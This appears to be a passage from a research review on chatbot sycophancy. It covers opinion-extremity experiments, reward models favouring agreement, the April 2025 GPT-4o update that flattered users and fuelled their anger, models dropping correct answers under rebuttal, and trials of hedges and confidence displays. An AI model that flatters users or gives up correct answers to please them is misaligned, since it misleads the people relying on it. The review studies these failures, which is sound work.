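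Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots' agreement about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their view, some with a version instructed to question it, and some with unmodified GPT-4o. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and replacing gun control with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

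Iyer reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme, meaning further from the middle of the scale, and made people 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation on subjects where many people had settled views.

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot also became more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect is closer to what Cheng and colleagues mean by social sycophancy than the increase in certainty about gun control is.

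The third experiment separated the effects of praise and evidence, since a sycophantic conversation can contain both. Rathje and colleagues had 1,183 people talk to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts supporting the user's view, while others only validated it. The questioning chatbots also either gave facts or didn't. People's opinions ended up more extreme after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the questioning one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more.

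People liked the chatbot for its validation, but their opinions changed mainly because of one-sided evidence. This matches the simulations in which a chatbot misled users by choosing which true facts to report. A chatbot could therefore drop the compliments and still push people towards extremes by choosing facts that suit their views. Similarly, the damage in the debugging experiment came from code and advice that followed from the student's mistake, and praise alone would probably have done less harm.

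### Why agreement looks unbiased

In Rathje's experiments, people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. They were partly right about the questioning ones, because a chatbot that challenges whatever view the user holds is not weighing the evidence. Participants did not recognize that a chatbot that supports whatever view the user holds is not weighing the evidence either.

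Much of this could be belief-based trust, which is sound only when the person's confidence is justified and the adviser answers independently of their views. Participants could not test whether the chatbot answered independently, because they saw only what it told someone with their own views. If they had also read its replies to someone with opposing views, they would have seen that it agreed with both sides.

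People's ratings of an agreeable chatbot therefore seem to depend on what other evidence they can see. They preferred it in personal and political conversations, where nothing contradicted it. The debugging students could see that their program's scores weren't improving, and they rated the two chatbots about the same. Carro's participants trusted the agreeable chatbot less, most clearly when they learned that its answers were wrong. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

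In the experiments on opinions and conflicts, researchers also mostly compared chatbots that agreed with users to chatbots that disagreed. People who prefer a supportive chatbot to a disapproving one may not prefer it to one that is polite, accurate and willing to acknowledge their good points.

### How close ordinary chatbots come

A chatbot that researchers have instructed to agree may be more sycophantic than any that people normally use. If so, the experiments would show effects that chatbots could have, rather than the effects they have in normal use. Some of the experiments also included a default chatbot, with no instructions about agreement, which makes it possible to test this objection.

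Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people each talk to one of three chatbots about a relationship problem they cared about. One chatbot affirmed their thinking, one challenged it and one was a popular model with its default settings. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean account of the experiment, people liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. People given the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and how much thought people put into their replies.

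On this evidence, instructing a chatbot to be agreeable about relationships changes little, because it is already agreeable. But Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether they made better decisions. People may write at length to a challenging chatbot just to defend themselves. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people might come to trust a chatbot more over several months even if it seems irritating at first.

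Naveed and Fain compared a default chatbot with instructed ones more thoroughly. They ran four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini through a series of automated tests. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no such instructions.

| Test | Objective | Default | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view (50% would be neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
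| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Took the side of both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Right answer after a user pressed for a wrong one | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gave warmer feedback when the user liked the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The objection holds more for some behaviours than for others. The default version was about halfway between the extremes in agreeing with stated views, and somewhat closer to the sycophantic end in accepting assumptions. It was at least as responsive as the strongly sycophantic version to a user who liked a piece of work, but far less willing to take both sides of a conflict or to give up a correct answer. An experiment such as Carro's, in which a chatbot always endorses false claims, therefore exaggerates the sycophancy people usually meet, but one in which a chatbot praises users'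 writing may not.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The objective version got the lower ratings mentioned earlier, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The two sycophantic versions were more agreeable than the default, but their ratings did not differ significantly from its ratings.

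The objective version may have lost approval because it disagreed or because of its tone when it did. The instructions changed both together, so Naveed and Fain could not tell which mattered. This gap is important because developers could fix an abrupt tone without making the chatbot less accurate.

People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of conversations, about equally often with all four versions. But compared with the default, the objective version shifted opinions towards disagreement with the proposed policies, though not necessarily away from each person's initial opinion. Average confidence rose by similar amounts with every version. People became less confident in 13.9% of conversations with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall difference between versions just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). With about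 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed changes as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve two e-mails, one a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. The objective version led people to add about 15 words on average and the mildly sycophantic one about 7, but another AI model rated the finished e-mails equally good. Short complaints may leave little room for criticism to help. The critical chatbot helped a great deal in the debugging task, which was harder.

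For political opinions, default chatbots look less harmful than those instructed to be agreeable. In Rathje's first experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's opinions, although the researchers had expected it to. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed disagreements more than one instructed to be sycophantic. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, however, the default chatbot did no better than one that confirmed people's guesses, though the margin of error was wide.

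The objection is weakest for personal conflicts. Besides Hall and Hart's result, Cheng and colleagues report that the agreeable chatbot in their live experiment affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. The imagined disputes are less typical, because the researchers chose ones in which GPT-4o had sided with a person the forum blamed.

These experiments don't show how sycophantic a particular chatbot is today, because their default versions ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini and a company can change a model's behaviour with a single update. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in progress, by Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo with Sinan Aral, that measures how sycophantic leading models are and how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. Testing several levels would show whether the harm grows steadily with agreement or appears only near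 the extreme, which comparing one agreeable chatbot with one critical chatbot cannot show.

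## Ratings, incidents and surveys from chatbots in use

Experiments on how a specially instructed chatbot influences people can involve a few hundred volunteers, while companies can observe hundreds of millions of people using ordinary chatbots. These users choose between answers, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and complain when something goes wrong. They have real questions and often care about the result, but companies rarely know what they believed before asking or whether the answers they liked were right.

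### From a choice to a score

When a rater picks one of two answers, a company learns only which one the rater preferred. A reward model turns many such choices into scores. In the standard method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters pick one kind of answer 56% of the time, its score ends up about 0.24 higher than the other's. The reason for a choice does not enter the calculation, so a rater who picks an answer because it is correct raises its score as much as one who picks it because it is flattering.

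In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to work out why raters preferred some answers to others. (A different team studied leading questions.) They took 15,000 pairs of answers from ratings collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that had not been used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same ratings.

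No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points when everything else was equal. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer.

Training can magnify a shift as small as 50% to 56%. In the earlier worked example, a 56% preference for the agreeing answer, instead of 62%, would still have raised the model's endorsement of a false belief from 30% to about 53%.

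However, the feature was broader than sycophancy because it covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs. Giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe, for example, would have counted as a match. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement when they analysed three collections of ratings. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. In the remaining comparisons, the two were equally agreeable.

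| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The largest preference for misplaced agreement came from Chatbot Arena, where real users vote and may hold the beliefs they express. This is consistent with people judging a flattering answer less harshly when the mistake is their own. But the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

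### A persuasive error beside a correction

To test more directly whether raters reward falsehoods, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. The researchers had picked the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the two replies.

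The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when an earlier Claude model had rated the misconception as more likely to be true. The researchers report that people chose the persuasive error "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive error above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the error above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time.

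The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. People who did would have been choosing between an answer that agreed with them and one that corrected them, so the experiment probably understates how often mistaken users prefer the wrong answer.

Even if raters reward agreement, their ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. A model usually learns first to continue text, then to imitate sample answers, and finally to produce answers that people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models after each stage. On three tests of sycophancy, the models already scored at least 92% as high after the imitation stage as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

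One of the models, OLMo 3, sided with users' stated opinions 80% of the time after learning from sample answers, 82% after preference training, and 94% after a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. People's approval is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of this agreement. But these were small models, and a company that trains on its own users' ratings might see a larger effect from them.

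### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o with a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give ChatGPT's answers, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The signal was one of several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

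The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update despite its testers' unease because users liked it.

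The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed short-term approval. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

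A calculation with invented numbers shows how users' approval can favour the worse model. Suppose users are right in 70 of 100 conversations, and approve of 90% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that don't. A chatbot that is always right agrees with them 70 times and contradicts them 30 times, so it gets 63 + 18 = 81 approvals. A chatbot that always agrees gets 90, although 30 of its answers are wrong.

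OpenAI published no figures from its trial with users and changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The incident is good evidence that relying on users' approval can lead a company to release a sycophantic model. It is much weaker evidence of how many users came to believe something false, because people who were taken in by the flattery had no reason to complain.

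### How often chatbots agree with mistaken users

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The 58% figure mentioned earlier comes from SycEval, a test in which a model answers a question and the researchers then send a rebuttal, whether or not the answer was right. Yang and colleagues explain that a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "progressive" sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong as "regressive".

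The 58% includes both progressive and regressive cases. Only 14.7% of cases were regressive, so about 43% were progressive, about three times as many. A model that gives way to any objection is unreliable, but a user whose objection is correct still ends up with a better answer. The 14.7% is therefore a better measure of harm than the 58%.

Even that figure can mislead, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the model did not start with a right answer. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news source had given a particular number, which was usually wrong. The models abandoned a right answer in 8.2% of all trials, but they had started with one in only 36.5%, so they abandoned about 22% of their right answers.

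Stronger pressure can have a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues repeated the SycEval test with four increasingly forceful kinds of rebuttal, the finished versions of their three small models changed right answers to wrong ones at rates between 43% and 68%.

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues found much lower rates in a *Scientific Reports* study, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. They repeated each of 100 false statements to seven models, 50 times in a row. The models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. ChatGPT 3.5 had the highest rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, with four affirmations in 5,000 replies.

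These rates are low partly because many of the statements, such as "Cheese is green", were easy to reject, and repeating a statement adds no argument for it. The average also doesn't show how the rate changed during the conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it was given them and 18 by the fiftieth time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to resist almost all falsehoods in this study, but it came last of the 13 models in Ashkinaze's test. It kept its right answer only 53% of the time when given a wrong claim, while GPT-5, the best model, did so 92% of the time. A model's rate of sycophancy is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test. Rodriguez's team tested only older models, so its rates don't show how the chatbots people use now behave.

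In *Study*, the University of Arizona's account of the research, Kelley reports that all seven models were more likely to accept falsehoods on obscure topics. Users are also less likely to know the truth about these topics. When the researchers showed models their own false replies in a new conversation, four of the seven corrected all of theirs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false replies. Starting a new conversation may therefore help a user who has been arguing with a chatbot, but it isn't a reliable check.

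Information about the user can also make a chatbot more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An ordinary test that starts with an empty conversation would miss this effect.

### Errors nobody asked for

Users also get wrong answers without pressuring the chatbot. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR, describes how chatbots answered voters' questions before the November 2026 midterm elections. A consultancy had tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), in October 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9%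 contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

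These error rates apply to questions the researchers chose, and voters may have asked easier or harder ones. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) also reports substantial gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions, so an average may not describe what a given voter saw.

Another test produced a much higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on elections and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers. Counting every answer that contains an error makes long answers look worse. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 96% chance of being right, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

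NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories spread by foreign states, and they did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

A wrong voter registration deadline may be harder for a user to recognise than propaganda. Few voters are already sure of the date, and the wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. A user could catch the error by looking up the date on an election office's website, but not by reading the answer more carefully.

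### How people say they recognise a wrong answer

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews in 2024 with 25 people about their use of ChatGPT. Most said they could generally tell whether an answer was right, especially if they knew the subject. One participant noticed errors when the wording seemed odd. Others relied on intuition or looked the answer up on Google.

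Studies of how people behave give reasons to doubt all of these methods. Knowing a subject helps, as the experienced radiologists showed, but in *The Decision to Verify*, people who merely felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept wrong answers about it. Odd wording is a weak clue when wrong explanations read much like right ones, as they did in Danry's experiment. Shaw and Nave's participants did little better than chance when they relied on intuition.

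Many people never look things up, although doing so should help them judge a chatbot's answers. In Recchia's study, participants became more confident even in wrong answers after looking things up.

People may overestimate their ability to spot a chatbot's errors because they remember only the errors they noticed. Someone who has caught 10 of a chatbot's 50 errors can recall 10 successes and no failures. An interview cannot correct this, because neither the participant nor the interviewer knows about the other 40.

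The people Gaba's team interviewed were more cautious about particular situations. Seventeen of the 25 were reluctant to trust ChatGPT to help a doctor with a diagnosis. In an imagined quiz with money at stake, 13 said they would choose a search engine, a book or an online community, and 6 said they would choose ChatGPT. These answers are predictions about what they would do, and the group was small and recruited mainly through universities and social media.

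Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users. Most agreed that a model should keep a correct answer when given a conflicting claim, and most said they would trust and use a model less if it didn't.

Users can penalise a chatbot for giving in to a mistaken correction only if they notice the mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks the chatbot has made an error will see its changed answer as a willingness to accept correction. This may be why people can sincerely say they want accuracy and still give the more accurate chatbot lower ratings, as in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

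### What a log leaves out

If a voter asked a chatbot when registration closes, read a wrong date and left, the company's log would look the same whether the voter believed the date, rejected it or went to check it. A thumbs-up would show that the voter liked the answer, but not whether the date was right or matched what they already believed.

Some messages contain clues to what the user already believed. A user who asks "Isn't the deadline 20 October?" probably has that date in mind, but may be fairly sure of it or may only have seen it once on a poster. A user who replies "Are you sure?" may have spotted an error or may ask this every time. Users also choose whether to rate answers, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

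Public incidents such as the Mata case sometimes provide the missing information. But people usually investigate a mistake only after someone notices it, so these cases cannot show how often people accept errors and never find out.

A company could collect better data by asking a small random sample of users what they expect the answer to be, and how sure they are, before showing them the chatbot's reply. It could then ask them again and have specialists check the replies. Writing down an answer might make people more likely to defend it, so the company would also need a second random group who answered only after seeing the reply.

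## Trials of showing uncertainty

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones in most experiments that measured this. A chatbot could help by marking the answers that are likely to be wrong. It might open with "I'm not sure", show its confidence as a percentage, highlight a doubtful figure or decline to answer. Trials of these methods have had mixed results, partly because a sign of doubt can also make people distrust a right answer.

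### When a sign of doubt helps

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and expresses doubt in 30% of its answers. The user accepts every answer given without doubt, but works out the other questions alone and gets 60% of them right.

If half of the 30 hedged answers in every 100 are right, 65 of the other 70 (93%) must be right for the chatbot to be right 80% of the time overall. A user who accepts those 70 answers and answers the remaining 30 questions alone gets 65 right from the first group and 18 from the second. The total is 83, three more than the user would get by accepting every answer. If the chatbot places its hedges at random, only 56 of the 70 answers without a hedge are right, and the user's total falls to 74.

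On each hedged question, this user replaces the chatbot's answer with their own. This helps only if the user is right more often than the chatbot on those questions. So the chatbot has to hedge where it tends to be wrong, and the user has to know or be able to find the correct answer to some questions the chatbot got wrong. If the same questions are hard for both, and the user gets only 45% of the hedged ones right, even the well-placed hedges lower the total to 78 or 79.

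Real users can also read a hedged answer more carefully or check it against another source, and then accept it if it still seems right.

### Medical questions with random hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw a search chatbot's answers, which the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Four were right and four were wrong.

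For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. The percentages below are estimates from statistical models, so the first column isn't exactly the average of the other two.

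| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Chatbot, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Chatbot, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Chatbot, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly improved users' accuracy. They also reduced users' agreement with the chatbot from 80.9% to 74.8%, and their confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not significant.

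Random hedges helped in this trial, where the chatbot was right only half the time. People without it got 74% of the questions right, mostly by searching the internet, so almost anything that sent people back to a search engine would have improved their answers. Participants shown first-person hedges reported searching more often when an answer was hedged (34%) than when it wasn't (23%).

Random hedges could make people less accurate overall if the chatbot were better. When people in the first-person group saw a hedge, their accuracy fell from about 93% to 89% on the chatbot's right answers and rose from 44% to 52% on its wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate chatbot, first-person hedges would lower their overall accuracy once the chatbot was right more than about 70% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. These are rough estimates from an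 exploratory analysis, and people would probably react differently to a chatbot they had found to be reliable.

Even when the wrong answer had no hedge, the first-person group also caught more errors than the group without hedges (44% against 33%). Seeing the chatbot express doubt now and then may have made people more careful in general. But the impersonal group showed no such difference, so the result may be due to chance.

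### What models know and what their wording conveys

To place hedges better than at random, a developer needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong. The probabilities that a model computes while producing an answer give some indication of this. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with the judgements of 301 people, who read a model's explanation of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On the measure of discrimination used earlier, the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

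The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely and also rose with length, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with only a statement of the model's certainty (0.57).

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. In the long, unsure version of its explanation, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

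Steyvers and colleagues next asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They went back to the judgements they had already collected and kept only those where the wording happened to match. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

Yet participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Participants could tell which answers to doubt, but they knew too little about the subjects to replace them with better ones. A real trial might have turned out differently, because participants could have learned over time that the hedges were worth heeding, and they might have been allowed to look things up.

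These models are old, and newer ones are right much more often, but that does not make their stated confidence accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the ratings had more to do with how committed a model was to its answer than with whether the answer was correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models' confidence is systematically out of line with reality and that the usual measures of calibration miss much of the problem. It argues that the problem is especially clear when a model works as an agent and must repeatedly decide whether to act, check its results or ask for help.

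### Highlighting doubtful figures

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't tell the reader which part to check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tried marking individual numbers instead.

The first experiment had no highlighting and showed how much people needed it. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to the car's length. Some used a search engine and others used a tool running on GPT-3.5. The tool cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on the first four pairs its users were about as accurate as people with the search engine. For the fifth pair, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. There, 93% of search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the tool.

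Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked only one question about the fifth pair of cars. All 23 who got a wrong reply chose the wrong car, and all 7 who got a right reply chose the right one. The 11 people who asked at least four questions, typically about one measurement at a time, got accurate replies and chose correctly. Tool users and search engine users rated their results equally reliable, but tool users enjoyed the task much more.

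In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool running on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. Others saw the same red highlighting, plus the more probable measurements in green. On the pair that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

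Highlighting figures in red prompted people to check. Among those who saw the highlighting and began by asking the tool for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the previous pair, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult pair. Of the 19 people who began the same way without highlighting, only 2 asked a useful follow-up on either pair.

Conditions in this experiment were close to ideal for highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so the errors were usually red and anyone who asked again got the right figure. Ordinary chatbots often repeat a mistake, and can do so with high confidence. Even in the experiment's favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

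A later trial used the confidence a model actually produced, and its results were much less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it as a single score for the whole answer, as a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or as red shading on individual words.

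| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading words increased agreement with the model by about 6 points, whether its answer was right or wrong. This may be because most words had little or no shading, which could make an answer look well supported. A word's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing, so it can be low when the model's probability for the fact is high, or the reverse.

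The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and ran fewer web searches. Since their accuracy hardly changed, the diagram may have saved them some effort. But it may also have led people to rely on the diagram instead of an outside source, which would be risky if it showed high confidence in a wrong answer. The displays looked different and used different methods of estimating confidence, so the trial can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of design.

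### Labels and percentages

People disagree about what a confidence score means, even though a number looks more precise than "I'm not sure". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

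Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence. On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The indicator's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, or between labels, percentages and sentences.

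In real use, a good indicator would show "high" more often for correct answers. Here the researchers paired indicator levels with answers regardless of accuracy, and the results show that people will believe a misleading indicator about as readily as a helpful one. Participants gave their impressions of a single screenshot and made no decisions. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which people did make decisions, also found that participants' confidence depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was correct.

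Confidence scores can influence decisions without improving them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which people were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation when it came with a high confidence score. Their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also describes a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on its stated confidence. Chatbot users often don't learn whether an answer was right, so they may have little besides the stated confidence to judge it by.

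### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also say nothing when it is unsure. Users then have to answer alone, as in the worked example.

Models are not yet good at choosing which questions to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on questions with no reliable answer, such as those that are vague or based on a false premise. It found that larger models were hardly any better at declining than smaller ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models sometimes decline because of how the prompt is written, for instance because it offers "Unknown" as an option. A user who takes such a response as a sign that the question is hard would be misled.

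An AI's silence on some decisions may also affect how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth. The instructions said the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. The AI advised everyone on the last two decisions.

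The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest accepted this final advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes been silent, and 38% if it had always advised. The others accepted it slightly less often after silence (68% against 73%), but this difference was not significant. The two groups' reactions to silence differed significantly (p = 0.016).

The AI's silences seem to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing patience. When their first choice was a poor one, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those for whom the AI was sometimes silent, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by mental effort, since the experts found the task less demanding with the silences. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The AI may also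 have annoyed the experts it always advised. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended a particular good option to them even if they had already chosen an equally good one. The researchers looked for signs that disagreement had put these experts off and found none, though with so few experts they could have missed a moderate effect.

All of the advice in this trial was sound, so accepting it could do no harm. The trial therefore shows that selective silence can reduce underreliance among people who think they know the subject, but not whether those people would also have accepted more bad advice.

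### Congruent answers and expert users

Users should give a hedge as much weight when the chatbot agrees with them as when it disagrees. Suppose the user in the worked example is 70% sure of one of two options, and the chatbot is equally accurate whichever option is correct. A hedged answer is right half the time, so it is uninformative, and the user should stay 70% sure whether the chatbot agrees or not. An unhedged answer should multiply the odds of the option it gives by 13, so agreement would take the user from 70% to 97%.

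People with confirmation bias might ignore a chatbot's hedge when they like the answer and use it to dismiss the answer when they don't. They would then become surer after a hedged answer that agreed with them, but no less sure after one that disagreed. Hedges would therefore be least useful to people whose false beliefs the chatbot confirms.

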